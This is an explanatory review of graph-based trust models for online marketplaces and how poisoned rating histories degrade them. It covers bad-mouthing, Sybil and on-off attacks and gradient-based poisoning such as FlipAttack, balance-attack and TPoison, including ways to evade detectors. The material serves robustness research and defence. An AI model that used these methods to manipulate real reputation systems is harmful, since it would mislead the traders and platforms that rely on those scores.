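# Robustness of graph-based trust and reputation models to poisoned interaction histories

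## What does a graph trust model learn from, and what does it predict?

A trust model estimates how much one participant in a network will trust another, often before the two have dealt with each other. Marketplaces, social networks and networks of connected devices use these estimates to recommend services, control access or identify attackers. Graph-based models work from a record of who rated whom. Most of the recent ones use a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that computes on nodes and the links between them.

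The record is unreliable when the people who write to it are dishonest. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) mention in *TrustGuard* that the review site Yelp identified about 16% of its restaurant ratings as dishonest. Such ratings can mislead a model about the participant being rated and about what a trustworthy participant looks like in general. Robustness researchers measure how much of its accuracy a model keeps when the record contains dishonest ratings.

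### A market of five

Take five traders who rate one another over two months.

| Month | Who rates | Who receives the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ana | Ben | trust |
| January | Ben | Chloe | trust |
| January | Dev | Chloe | trust |
| February | Ana | Dev | trust |
| February | Chloe | Ben | distrust |
| February | Eli | Chloe | distrust |

In a trust graph, each trader is a node and each rating is an arrow, or directed edge, from the person who gave it (the trustor) to the person who received it (the trustee). Each edge has a sign, trust or distrust. Direction matters when, for example, Ben trusts Chloe but Chloe distrusts him. *TrustGNN* (Huo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) defines the relationship from one node to another and the relationship back as two separate things to predict.

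Ana has never dealt with Chloe, so the graph has no arrow from Ana to Chloe yet. Predicting whether Ana will trust Chloe is an edge-level prediction, because the model predicts the label that arrow would have.

Many models also account for time, usually with snapshots. A snapshot combines all the ratings from one interval, here a month, into a single graph and discards their order. Long intervals hide people who switch quickly between honest and dishonest behaviour, as Usman and Lee point out in *DGTEN* (2025), and short intervals leave very few ratings in each graph.

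### From ratings to a prediction

A graph neural network represents each participant by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Lin, Gao and Li, in *Guardian*, start with 128 numbers per user, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Let Ben start at 0.6, Dev at 0.3 and Eli at 0, and let trust count as 1 and distrust as −1. (Real models learn how to translate a rating into numbers.)

In one round of message passing, Chloe's node receives a message from everyone who rated her. Each message pairs the rater's embedding with the rating, so Ben's is (0.6, 1), Dev's is (0.3, 1) and Eli's is (0, −1). Their average, (0.3, 0.33), describes Chloe as a trustee. The one rating she gave, distrust of Ben, yields a second pair, (0.6, −1), which describes her as a trustor. A layer of learned weights combines these four numbers into her new embedding.

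In symbols, with $h_v$ for the embedding of participant $v$, $w_{u \leftarrow v}$ for the rating that $v$ gave $u$, and $\|$ for placing one list after another, the trustee half of the step is

$$m_{u \leftarrow v} = h_v \,\|\, W_{te}\, w_{u \leftarrow v}, \qquad h_u^{te} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} m_{u \leftarrow v},$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ people who rated $u$. The trustor half, $h_u^{tr}$, has the same form and runs over the people $u$ rated. The new embedding is $h_u = \sigma(W(h_u^{te} \,\|\, h_u^{tr}) + b)$. Here $W_{te}$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the model learns, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function.

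Everyone else's embedding changes in the same round. A second round repeats the step with the updated embeddings, so Chloe's embedding now also reflects some of how others rated Ben. Guardian and TrustGuard both use three rounds in their standard settings. If the whole record is treated as one graph, three rounds are enough for Eli's rating to affect Ana's embedding. The rating changes Chloe's embedding in the first round, Ben's and Dev's in the second, and Ana's in the third, although Ana has never dealt with Eli or Chloe.

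To predict whether Ana will trust Chloe, the model places Ana's final embedding in front of Chloe's and passes the joined list through one more learned layer:

$$p_{u \to v} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W'(h_u \,\|\, h_v) + b'\big).$$

The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the output is 0.7 for trust and 0.3 for distrust, the model predicts trust. Putting Chloe first makes the model predict trust in the opposite direction, and the result may differ.

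Snapshot models such as TrustGuard run message passing separately on each snapshot. They then combine each participant's embeddings from all the snapshots, using learned weights for the different months, and make the prediction from the result.

Training adjusts all the weights so that the predictions match the recorded ratings as closely as possible. The ratings are therefore used twice, as the channels along which messages travel and as the answers the model has to reproduce. If Eli lied, his rating changed Chloe's trustee average, which would otherwise have been (0.45, 1), and also added a false answer to the training data.

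Distrust is rare in real records, so TrustGuard and DGTEN both use a weighted penalty for mistakes. In DGTEN the weight is inversely proportional to how common a label is. Where trust ratings outnumber distrust ratings nine to one, DGTEN penalizes a mistake on a distrust rating nine times as heavily as one on a trust rating. This is a sensible correction for imbalance, but the extra weight also applies to any fabricated distrust rating that gets into the training labels.

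### The models that came before

The simplest way to use ratings is to average them. Two of Chloe's three ratings are positive, and everyone who asks about her gets that same answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Graph Neural Networks for Trust Evaluation*, that such statistical methods are of little use for new users or those with few interactions.

Methods that compute trust through a graph were already a major part of the field when Jiang, Wang and colleagues surveyed it in *Understanding Graph-based Trust Evaluation in Online Social Networks* (2016). Rule-based models compute trust separately for each trustor by following chains of ratings outward from that person. Lin and colleagues give an example on a scale from 0 to 3, in which A trusts B at 3, B trusts C at 2, and A therefore trusts C at 2. When several chains lead to the same person, a second rule combines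 them.

In the market of five, two chains run from Ana to Chloe, one through Ben and one through Dev, and every link in both is a trust rating. Eli's ratings don't affect Ana's estimate because no chain from Ana passes through him. A pure path model thus has modest built-in protection, because a stranger's false ratings cannot affect Ana's estimate until someone in her chains rates the stranger.

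But path models give no answer where no path exists, and experts have to write their rules for discounting and combining trust by hand. Guardian, the first graph neural network for trust evaluation, learns its rules from data and doesn't assume that a path exists. This lets it handle newcomers, but it also lets Eli's rating count.

Lin and colleagues tested Guardian on PGP, a network of people who vouch for one another's encryption keys. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers for a label that are right with the share of that label's cases that the model finds. Guardian scored 87.1%, well above the 67.3% for OpinionWalk, a path-search model. On Advogato, a community of open-source developers, Guardian roughly equalled the best earlier neural model, NeuralWalk (74.3% to 74.0%), and ran up to 2,827 times faster. None of these tests included an attack. In its passage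 on robustness, the paper varies only the size of the training set.

Guardian's plain average gives every neighbour equal weight, and most of its successors were designed to change that. According to Luo and colleagues, GATrust uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each neighbour or property, and it adds personal features such as hobbies.

TrustGNN builds the older idea of chains into the network. Huo and colleagues encode each type of rating as a rotation in the complex plane. Propagation along a chain applies these rotations in sequence, $h_u \circ r_1 \circ \dots \circ r_k$, and the trustor's view of the same chain uses the inverse rotations. Learned weights set how much each type of chain contributes.

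*Medley*, by Lin and Li, adds time to trust prediction by converting the exact moment of each rating into a vector of sines and cosines. It uses attention so that some ratings, especially recent ones, can count for more than others. Unlike a snapshot model, it needs a precise timestamp for every rating.

Wang and colleagues reviewed these four models before presenting their own and concluded that none of them considers attacks, and that all four assume honest participants and fair ratings. This conclusion is about the models' design, and a model with no defence might still hold up under some attacks. Luo and colleagues also list MATA, a model outside these four that has a module for detecting suspicious participants. TrustGuard gives less weight to ratings between dissimilar participants. DGTEN does something similar and adds an estimate of uncertainty.

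### The records behind the results

Most robustness results for these models are based on data from two Bitcoin marketplaces. Users there were anonymous, so the sites let them rate one another to protect against fraud.

| Dataset | Participants | Ratings | Labels | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-OTC | 5,881 | 35,592 | trust (about 90%), distrust | yes |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 3,775 | 24,186 | trust (about 94%), distrust | yes |
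| Advogato | 6,541 | 51,127 | four levels | no |
| PGP | 38,546 | 317,979 | four levels | no |

Both Bitcoin records run from November 2010 to January 2016. Participants received an average of only about six ratings each in that time, so a small group of liars can match or outnumber a typical participant's honest raters.

The two Bitcoin datasets do not mark which ratings are false. Wang and colleagues say the datasets lack malicious edges, so they insert fabricated ratings of their own. But the sites collected ratings because fraud was a worry, and five years of anonymous trading without one dishonest rating would be remarkable. A score on "clean" data therefore measures agreement with the recorded ratings, including any false ones.

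The Advogato and PGP datasets grade people as Observer, Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. None of these levels means outright distrust. The datasets also lack timestamps, so they cannot be used to test attacks that unfold over time. Epinions, a consumer-review site whose users marked one another as trusted or distrusted, is another familiar source of trust data. Lin and colleagues mention it as an example but run their experiments on Advogato and PGP.

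The Bitcoin datasets also lack the personal features that GATrust, one of the usual comparison models, takes as input. Wang and colleagues gave it eight random numbers per participant instead, so its weak results on these datasets are poor evidence of how it would perform with real features.

### Scoring predictions when distrust is rare

When nine in ten ratings are trust ratings, accuracy is a poor measure of a model. Suppose a test contains 900 trust edges and 100 distrust edges. One model labels 100 edges as distrust and is right about 50 of them. It misses the other 50 distrust edges and mislabels 50 trust edges, so its accuracy is 90%. A model that predicts trust for every edge also reaches 90% but detects none of the distrust edges.

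The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, tells the two apart. With distrust as the class to detect, let $N$ be the number of edges in the test, $D$ the number that really are distrust, $F$ the number the model flags as distrust and $H$ the number it flags correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{N H - F D}{\sqrt{F D\,(N-F)(N-D)}}.$$

The first model's MCC is $(1000 \cdot 50 - 100 \cdot 100)/(100 \cdot 900)$, or 0.44. For the second, the formula gives 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention. MCC ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Flagging 100 edges at random would find 10 distrust edges on average, for an MCC of about 0. Usman and Lee treat distrust as the positive class, but the score would be the same if trust were the positive class.

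Guardian may have answered "trust" to almost every question in one published comparison. Lin and Li tested it against Medley on Bitcoin-Alpha and reported two F1 scores for Guardian, 84.6% when pooled over all answers and 77.6% when averaged over the two labels, weighted by their frequency. A model that always answered "trust" would get the same two scores, to within rounding, on a test set with 84.6% trust edges. That Guardian rarely answered "distrust" is an inference from this arithmetic, not a claim by Lin and Li. Guardian's underlying scores still ranked pairs better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 66.9%, compared with 50% for chance.

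Even without an attack, MCC on the Bitcoin records is modest. Wang and colleagues divide each record into ten snapshots, train on the first few and predict the next, then repeat this with a longer history until they reach the end. TrustGuard's average MCC over those eight forecasts is 0.389 on Bitcoin-OTC. Usman and Lee report 0.437 for DGTEN on the same task, which is about the level of the first model in the example. They describe this as a 12.34% improvement, which is relative; the absolute difference in MCC is 0.048.

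Both papers also test forecasts three snapshots ahead and predictions about newcomers. The longer forecast is harder, and TrustGuard's score on Bitcoin-OTC falls to 0.330.

How researchers split the data into training and test sets can affect the score more than which model they choose. TrustGuard has an MCC of 0.362 on Bitcoin-Alpha in its own paper. Luo and colleagues, who include two of TrustGuard's authors, trained it on the earliest 80% of the ratings, tested it on the remaining 20%, and got 0.188. A fall in MCC under attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the score without an attack comes from the same split of the same data.

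### Poisoning, and the two aims

Luo and colleagues distinguish poisoning attacks, which plant false material in a model's training data, from evasion attacks, which leave training alone and manipulate the input at prediction time. In a trust graph, the same false rating can be either, depending on when it is filed. If Eli's false rating is on the record when training begins, it is poisoning and can distort the learned weights used for every later prediction. If he files it after training has ended and the model reads the updated graph, it is evasion, and it affects the messages but not the weights. Retraining on the updated record would then turn it into poisoning.

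The review by Luo and colleagues lists bad-mouthing (giving false negative ratings to honest participants) separately from poisoning, as an attack on trust evaluation rather than on the neural network. The two categories overlap, because a bad-mouthing campaign during the training period puts false ratings into the data the model learns from, whether or not the attackers know anything about neural networks.

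Usman and Lee set two aims for a model whose history may contain such ratings. It should predict the trust level from one participant to another in a future interval, and it should estimate node uncertainty, meaning how little information it has about each participant. Even an accurate edge prediction, such as the 0.7 for Ana and Chloe, does not provide node uncertainty, because it describes a pair of people rather than a single person. We would expect node uncertainty to be higher for Eli, whom nobody has rated, than for Chloe, whom three people have rated.

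The aims also differ in how researchers can check them. If Ana later rates Chloe, her rating shows whether the prediction was right. The record contains no correct value for a model's uncertainty about Eli, so researchers have to test node uncertainty indirectly, for instance by checking whether predictions about high-uncertainty participants are wrong more often. Poisoning could also make the uncertainty estimate misleading. If ten more accounts repeat Eli's lie, Chloe's history grows longer, and a model whose uncertainty shrinks with the number of ratings will assign her a lower uncertainty even though her record has become less reliable.

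## How do false ratings enter the history?

A false rating usually enters the history the same way an honest one does, when somebody with an account submits it. An attacker with an ordinary account doesn't have to break into the site or know which model will process the ratings, but can't remove anyone else's rating. *CAT* (2025), which presents a trust model for networks that change over time, calls such attacks trust-oriented because they target the standing of particular participants. The paper distinguishes them from attacks on the graph neural network itself, in which someone who can see the whole graph calculates which links to add or remove.

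### Who fakes reviews, and when

The 16% figure for Yelp comes from *Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016). It is the share of restaurant reviews that Yelp's algorithm filtered out as suspicious. The true share of fake reviews could be higher or lower, because the algorithm can flag honest reviews and miss fake ones. Luca and Zervas treat filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud and offer evidence for doing so. Data on businesses that Yelp caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation also supported their main results.

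Their findings about who cheats are probably more useful for designing a test than the 16% figure. A restaurant is more likely to commit review fraud when it has few reviews or has recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, commit less of it. When competition increases, a restaurant becomes more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews. So neither false praise nor false criticism is spread randomly across businesses. The share of suspicious reviews also grew significantly over time.

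Yelp's ratings go in one direction, from customers to restaurants, so it is not a trust graph of the kind described above. The Bitcoin datasets have no equivalent of Yelp's filter, so there is no comparable figure for them.

### The forms of attack

| Attack | What the attackers do | What they need | What it leaves in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-mouthing | Give false distrust ratings to an honest participant | An account that can rate the victim | Distrust edges at odds with the victim's other ratings |
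| Good-mouthing, or ballot-stuffing | Give false trust ratings to a dishonest participant | An accomplice or a second account | Trust edges to someone whom others distrust |
| Collusion | Aim either kind of false rating at the same target as a group | Coordination | Many matching ratings of one target, often close together in time |
| False identities, or a Sybil attack | Rate from many accounts that one person controls | Cheap accounts | Accounts with short histories and a shared target |
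| On-off attack | Alternate between dishonest and honest periods | Time, and some honest dealings | Bursts of false ratings with normal behaviour in between |
| Slow poisoning | Enlarge a campaign a little in each interval | A growing supply of false ratings | A gradual rise in the total, without a sudden jump |

None of these traces proves an attack. The record contains the same distrust edge from Eli to Chloe whether Eli invented his complaint or Chloe cheated him. A burst of matching complaints could come from a gang, or from eight customers whom the same trader cheated in the same week.

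Good-mouthing is harder to spot where most ratings are positive, as in the Bitcoin records, because a few more positive ones look ordinary. Wang and colleagues expect it to do less damage than bad-mouthing, partly for this reason and partly because trust is easier to lose than to gain. *CAT* also treats bad-mouthing as more disruptive and uses collaborative bad-mouthing in its tests.

Collusion and false identities can look identical in a trust graph, which has a node for each account but doesn't show who controls it. Eight friends and one person with eight accounts can leave exactly the same edges. False identities take less effort, because one person only has to register eight times, while eight friends have to agree on a victim. New accounts with no other ratings are suspicious, but their owner can have them rate one another, or deal honestly with strangers for a while, before using them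 to post false ratings.

Researchers usually divide the Bitcoin records into ten snapshots of about six months each. Snapshots that long can hide a fast on-off attacker, because someone who cheats every other week would both cheat and trade honestly within a single snapshot.

### How many liars does it take?

*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes the effect of a single bad-mouther as small enough to ignore, but warns that a colluding group does affect trust based on recommendations. Simple averaging shows when these claims hold.

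If positive ratings count as 1 and negative ratings as −1, a trustee with seven positive ratings and one negative has an average of (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75. One false negative lowers the average to 5/9, or about 0.56, and the trustee still looks trustworthy. Six false negatives lower it to 0. Eight, as many as the original ratings, lower it to (7 − 9)/16, or −0.125, so the trustee looks slightly untrustworthy even though none of the original raters has changed their rating.

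More generally, if a trustee has $n$ ratings with average $a$, and attackers add another $n$ negative ones, the new average is

$$a' = \frac{na - n}{2n} = \frac{a-1}{2}.$$

Even a perfect record, with $a = 1$, falls to 0. The same number of false ratings of +1 gives $(a+1)/2$, so a trader whom everyone distrusts rises from −1 to 0.

The 2014 paper's reassuring claim about lone attackers therefore depends on the victim having many honest ratings. A newcomer with one positive rating sees their average drop to 0 after one dishonest negative rating and to −0.33 after two. Graph neural networks do more than average ratings, but a model with a plain mean aggregator, such as Guardian, carries this shift into the rest of its calculation.

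### Two recipes for fabricated ratings

Wang and colleagues simulate attacks on the Bitcoin records by adapting a method that Duan and colleagues (2020) used in research on detecting anomalous links. Usman and Lee describe a similar procedure but choose victims and attackers differently. In the comparison below, a "good" participant has more trust ratings than distrust ratings, and a "bad" one has the reverse.

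| | TrustGuard (Wang and colleagues) | DGTEN (Usman and Lee) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of bad-mouthing | Random 10% of good participants in the test set | Random 10% of good participants |
| Targets of good-mouthing | All bad participants in the test set | Random 10% of bad participants |
| Ratings that decide good or bad | Those connected to the participant | Those the participant received |
| False ratings per target | The target's degree | The target's total degree |
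| Who gives them | A group, chosen by the borrowed method | The participants farthest from the target, one rating each |
| On-off attack | Bad-mouthing in snapshots 1, 3, 5 and so on | Bad-mouthing of 10% of good participants in alternate snapshots |
| Slow poisoning | Not included | Good-mouthing of a share of bad participants that rises towards 15% |

A participant's degree is the number of ratings connected to them, and total degree counts both the ratings they gave and those they received. An attack sized by total degree is therefore stronger than the averaging example suggests. If the trustee with eight ratings had also rated eight other people, their total degree would be 16, and 16 false negatives would bring the average to −10/24, or −0.42. Wang and colleagues write only "degree", but they probably mean total degree, because the average of 12.1 that they report for Bitcoin-OTC counts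 both directions. Twelve false ratings, added to the six or so that the average participant has received, would make up two-thirds of the new total.

Wang and colleagues chose this number to do as much harm as possible without wrecking the graph or making the false edges easy to detect. The attack is still large. If about 5,000 of Bitcoin-OTC's 5,881 participants count as good, bad-mouthing a tenth of them with an average of 12.1 ratings each takes about 6,050 false distrust ratings. The whole record contains only 3,563 real ones. The false ratings would make up about 15% of all ratings, close to the share that Yelp filtered. This rough estimate applies DGTEN's recipe to the full record. TrustGuard's recipe would add fewer because it draws victims only from the test set.

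TrustGuard draws its victims from the test set, which concentrates the attack on people whose ratings the model must later predict. DGTEN's victims can include people who never appear in the test, and false ratings of those people affect the score only indirectly. The good-mouthing attacks differ even more, because TrustGuard targets all the bad participants in a test set, while DGTEN targets a tenth of the bad participants. A given fall in MCC therefore doesn't mean the same thing under the two papers' attacks. TrustGuard's own comparison of bad-mouthing with good-mouthing also doesn't hold the number of false ratings constant.

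DGTEN's reported lead over TrustGuard under attack is hard to interpret. For clean data, Usman and Lee report the same TrustGuard scores as Wang and colleagues, down to the standard deviations, which suggests that they copied them. They don't say whether they reran TrustGuard with their own false ratings for the attack comparison. If they copied the attack scores too, the two models faced different attacks.

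The choice of distant attackers may also favour the defence. Both models reduce the weight of ratings between dissimilar participants, and distant participants are likely to have dissimilar embeddings. A rival trader with many of the same customers would be closer to the victim and perhaps harder to filter out. DGTEN's attackers are also existing participants, selected for distance rather than for any history of dishonesty. In effect, the simulation takes over established accounts for one rating each, so it doesn't test an attack by a crowd of newly registered accounts.

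Slow poisoning builds up gradually across the whole campaign, but each participant who benefits gets a sudden burst of false ratings. In snapshot $t$ of $T$, Usman and Lee select up to a fraction $0.15 \cdot t/T$ of the bad participants and give each one as many false trust ratings as that participant's total degree. With seven snapshots, the maximum share rises from 2.1% in the first to 15% in the last. They make a new random selection each time, so a participant selected in the second snapshot has about a 6% chance of being selected again in the third. If the same people stay in the pool throughout, about half of them are never selected. The test doesn't cover a fraudster who adds one or two false ratings to the same account every month, which would leave a different pattern.

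DGTEN simulates the off-phase of an on-off attack as a snapshot with no false ratings. This omits the good ratings that real attackers would collect by trading honestly during that phase, which would make their next false ratings more credible.

The attackers in both recipes choose targets based on the graph and the ratings, but they don't learn from the defence by checking which false edges the model discounted and trying others. Wang and colleagues leave attackers who study TrustGuard to future work. Usman and Lee argue that countering the basic attacks blocks most of the more elaborate ones, but they present no experiment on this. They also concede that coordinated attackers who fake similarity could get past DGTEN's defence, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

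### When do the false ratings arrive?

The papers give at least a schedule for attacks that unfold over time. In their attack experiments, Wang and colleagues train on the first seven snapshots and test on the eighth, or on the last three. If their on-off attackers keep alternating, the false ratings fall in snapshots 1, 3, 5 and 7, which includes the last snapshot before the forecast. An attack that began in the second snapshot would leave the seventh clean, and a model that gives more weight to recent behaviour might do better against it.

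For plain bad-mouthing and good-mouthing, neither paper states which snapshots receive the false ratings. Both describe the attack as corrupting the history. Wang and colleagues write that dishonest ratings mislead training, and Usman and Lee place the attacks in the data up to the end of the observation period. These descriptions suggest that the false ratings are in the training snapshots, but don't specify whether they are spread across them or concentrated in a few.

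Whether attackers spread false ratings over time or concentrate them could make a considerable difference. Suppose a participant received one honest rating in each of six snapshots, and attackers file 12 false ones against them. If the attackers spread these evenly, two of the three ratings in every snapshot are false. If they put them all in one snapshot, 12 of its 13 ratings are false, but the other five snapshots are unaffected. A model that combines snapshots might recover more easily from the concentrated attack, because five of the snapshots still contain only honest ratings.

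It would be worse if the test snapshots also contained false ratings, because the model would then score higher for predicting them and lower for resisting them. Nothing in either paper indicates that this happened, but a precise description of the injection step would rule it out. Usman and Lee promise to release their code on publication.

### The honest majority

Wang and colleagues assume that most participants in the graph are honest. They argue that people are unlikely to join a system where most behaviour is malicious, and that attackers would find it hard to control most of the system's resources.

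The first reason is about who joins, but honest people can also leave. A market that opened with an honest majority might lose it as fraud spreads and the victims stop trading. The second reason depends on the price of an account. Where registration is free and anonymous, one person with a script could create more than 3,775 accounts, the total in Bitcoin-Alpha. Requiring deposits, identity checks or a completed trade before rating would make this much more expensive.

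Even when most participants are honest, most of a particular person's ratings may be false. In Bitcoin-OTC, 1% of the participants is 59 accounts. If each of them rated the same 100 people, and each of those people had six honest ratings, then 59 of every victim's 65 ratings would be false. Both published recipes create a milder version of this by adding at least as many false ratings as the victim had already received, so at least half of the model's data about that person is false.

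Snapshots make such local majorities easier to obtain, because few people rate the same participant within one interval. Newcomers are most exposed, since two liars can outvote a newcomer's single honest rater. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants on Yelp were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews, which is also when a few fake ones change the average most.

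## How much more harm does a calculated attack do?

The attackers in the tests of TrustGuard and DGTEN pick their victims by a fixed rule. A calculated attacker estimates how much damage each possible false rating would do and makes the most damaging ones, up to a set limit. In published comparisons where attackers can falsify 5% of the ratings, calculated attacks range from doing no more harm than random false ratings to doing about seven times as much. These comparisons differ in their models, datasets and scores, and in what the attacker can change.

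### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Attacks against Signed Graph Analysis via Balance Poisoning*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\hat G \in \Phi(G;\Delta)} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{D}_{test}} \mathbb{I}\{f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_e = s_e\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

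Here $G$ is the original record and $\hat G$ is the record after the attacker's changes. The budget $\Delta$ caps the number of changes, and $\Phi(G;\Delta)$ is the set of records the attacker can reach within it. The trust model $f$, with weights $\theta$, predicts $f_\theta(\hat G)_e$ for edge $e$, whose true sign is $s_e$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the correct predictions on the test edges $\mathcal{D}_{test}$. The training error is $\mathcal{L}_{train}$.

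The part after "subject to" describes an operator who doesn't know about the attack and trains the model as usual on the altered record, producing the weights $\theta^*$. The attacker looks for the altered record that makes the trained model get the fewest test edges right. The two problems are nested because every change to the record changes the model the operator trains on it.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real market. To measure the effect of one set of false ratings, the attacker would have to train a model from scratch. If 80% of Bitcoin-Alpha's ratings are used for training, an attacker who may alter 5% of those has more than $10^{1600}$ sets to choose from. The attacker also doesn't know the true signs of the test edges, so they can't compute the quantity they want to minimise.

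### Gradients and surrogate models

Published attacks replace this search with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the result of a calculation changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Training uses gradients to find changes to the weights that reduce the error. Attackers instead calculate gradients for the ratings to find the changes that would increase the error most. They usually make the most promising change, recalculate, and repeat until they run out of budget.

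This is only an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while switching a rating from trust to distrust moves it from 1 to −1. Picking one change at a time can also miss ratings that do little damage alone but a lot together. The damage found by the published attacks is therefore a lower bound on the possible damage, and a better search might find more.

*Towards Secrecy-Aware Attacks Against Trust Prediction in Signed Social Networks* (Zhu, Michalak and colleagues, 2022) tests FlipAttack, an early calculated attack on trust prediction, against two models that are not graph neural networks. One of them, FeXtra, describes each pair of people with nine numbers and feeds these into a logistic regression. Four of the numbers count each person's trust and distrust links, one counts the pair's common neighbours, and four count the sign patterns on the paths through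 those neighbours. One false rating can therefore affect many predictions. If an attacker flips Ben's rating of Chloe, some of these numbers change for every pair that includes Ben or Chloe, and for some pairs that have one of them as a common neighbour.

Zhu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the target model to study the worst case. They used meta-gradients, which follow the effect of a changed rating through both training and the final prediction. For FeXtra, they also found a shortcut that turns the nested problem into a single one.

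An attacker without access to the target model's internals can train a surrogate model on the same ratings, calculate which changes would damage the surrogate most, and make those changes in the target's data. This can work because models trained on the same ratings are likely to depend on some of the same patterns. It works less well when the models combine the ratings differently.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model, and black-box or gray-box if the attacker knows less. The last two labels mean different things in different papers. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the black-box attacker can read all the training ratings and their signs, which is far more than an ordinary user could see on many sites. This assumption is more reasonable for an open market such as Bitcoin-OTC, where the ratings are public.

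### Poisoning the balance of a network

Some attacks need no surrogate because they target a regularity in the ratings. Balance theory, from social psychology, holds that a friend's friend tends to be a friend and a friend's enemy tends to be an enemy. If Ana trusts Ben and Ben distrusts Chloe, the theory predicts that Ana will distrust Chloe.

In a signed network, a triangle of three people is balanced if it contains an even number of distrust edges. Three trust edges are balanced, and so are one trust edge and two distrust edges. The balance degree of a network is the share of its triangles that are balanced:

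$$D_3(G) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^3) + \mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)}.$$

The matrix $A$ records each pair of people as 1 for trust, −1 for distrust or 0 for no rating. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(A^3)$ sums all three-step walks that return to their starting point, counting each as +1 if its triangle is balanced and −1 if it is unbalanced. Replacing $A$ with $|A|$ removes the signs, so $\mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)$ gives the total number of these walks. If nine in ten triangles are balanced, the ratio of the first trace to the second is 0.8, and the formula gives $(0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9$. Real signed networks typically score between 0.85 and 0.95.

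Many neural models for signed networks build this regularity into message passing. SGCN, one of the earliest, keeps two lists of numbers for each person. The positive list combines information from friends' positive lists and enemies' negative lists, and the negative list combines information from friends' negative lists and enemies' positive lists. In an unbalanced triangle, information about the same person can reach both of Ana's lists by different routes.

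Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the nested problem with a simpler one, in which the attacker flips signs to make $D_3(\hat G)$ as small as possible. The attacker needs neither the target model nor the test answers for this. Finding the best set of flips is still computationally intractable, so their balance-attack uses gradients to pick flips a few at a time.

In experiments on networks from Epinions, the technology site Slashdot and two Bitcoin markets, the balance degree started at 0.85 to 0.9. Flipping 20% of the signs at random reduced it to about 0.65. Calculated flips reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.55 with only 5% of the signs flipped, and to about 0.1 with 20%.

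The calculated attack also made predictions worse. RSGNN is a signed-network model designed to tolerate random errors in the ratings. Its predictions were scored by macro-F1, which gives the F1 scores for trust and distrust equal weight and so penalises a model that neglects distrust. On Bitcoin-OTC, RSGNN scored 0.755 without an attack and 0.657 after calculated flips of 5% of the signs. Random flips did comparable damage only when they changed 15% to 20% of the signs, which gave scores of 0.669 and 0.634 respectively.

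The advantage of calculated flips over random ones shrank as more signs were flipped. On Bitcoin-OTC, calculated flips reduced RSGNN's macro-F1 three times as much as random flips did when 5% of the signs were flipped, and about twice as much at 20%. A likely reason is that a greedy attacker makes the most damaging changes first, while each further batch of random flips is as likely as the last to hit important signs.

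A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs* (Zhou, Ai and colleagues, 2024), tested nine existing models against balance-attack and FlipAttack. FlipAttack was often stronger. On Bitcoin-OTC with 20% of the signs flipped, it left eight of the nine models with a lower area under the ROC curve than balance-attack did. By macro-F1, the two attacks were about even. The tables include no random baseline for FlipAttack, so they don't show how much of its damage came from the calculation.

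The follow-up compares balance-attack with random flips on four models, at a budget of 20%. Calculated flips usually did more damage, but on Epinions the result for two models, SGCL and UGCL, depended on the score. Their macro-F1 was lower after random flips, while their micro-F1, which pools all the answers, was lower after calculated flips.

A smaller problem with this comparison is that the follow-up's random-attack scores match those in the 2023 paper to the fourth decimal place, while some of its balance-attack scores differ by several points. For SDGNN on Bitcoin-OTC, for example, macro-F1 under the balance attack fell from 0.589 to 0.540. The follow-up's two sets of results therefore probably come from different rounds of experiments, and a gap of a few points between them may not mean much.

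A bigger doubt is whether anyone could carry out the attack. Balance-attack flips existing ratings anywhere in the network, but a participant can change only their own. To flip 5% of the training ratings on Bitcoin-OTC, about 1,420, an attacker would need access to the site's database or to the accounts of everyone who gave those ratings. Buying or registering new accounts, as in a Sybil attack, wouldn't let the attacker change them.

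The attack would also be conspicuous to an operator who measured balance, because it lowers balance from 0.9 to 0.1. Zhu and colleagues had already found that the basic form of FlipAttack was detectable because it disturbed the network's balance. They built detectors that caught it, then added penalties to the attacker's objective for the kinds of disturbance that make an attack detectable. They report that the refined attacks usually evaded these detectors and did almost as much damage. A different detector might still catch the refined attacks.

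### Attacks on graph neural networks for trust

The attacks above target models for signed networks in general, while *TPoison* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) targets Guardian. Its attacker knows the ratings but not Guardian's design or weights, and uses a surrogate model to choose false ratings.

The surrogate is a stripped-down graph neural network with two rounds of message passing and no non-linear step between them. Without that step, its two weight matrices merge into one, $W_C$, and the core of the model becomes

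$$\bar{A}^2 X W_C,$$

where $\bar A$ is a normalised table of who is connected to whom and $X$ holds the participants' features. This makes it cheap to estimate what one altered rating would do. But the simplification only suits networks in which links have no direction, so Zhao and colleagues divided the record into two graphs that keep the two directions between each pair apart. They scored each candidate on both.

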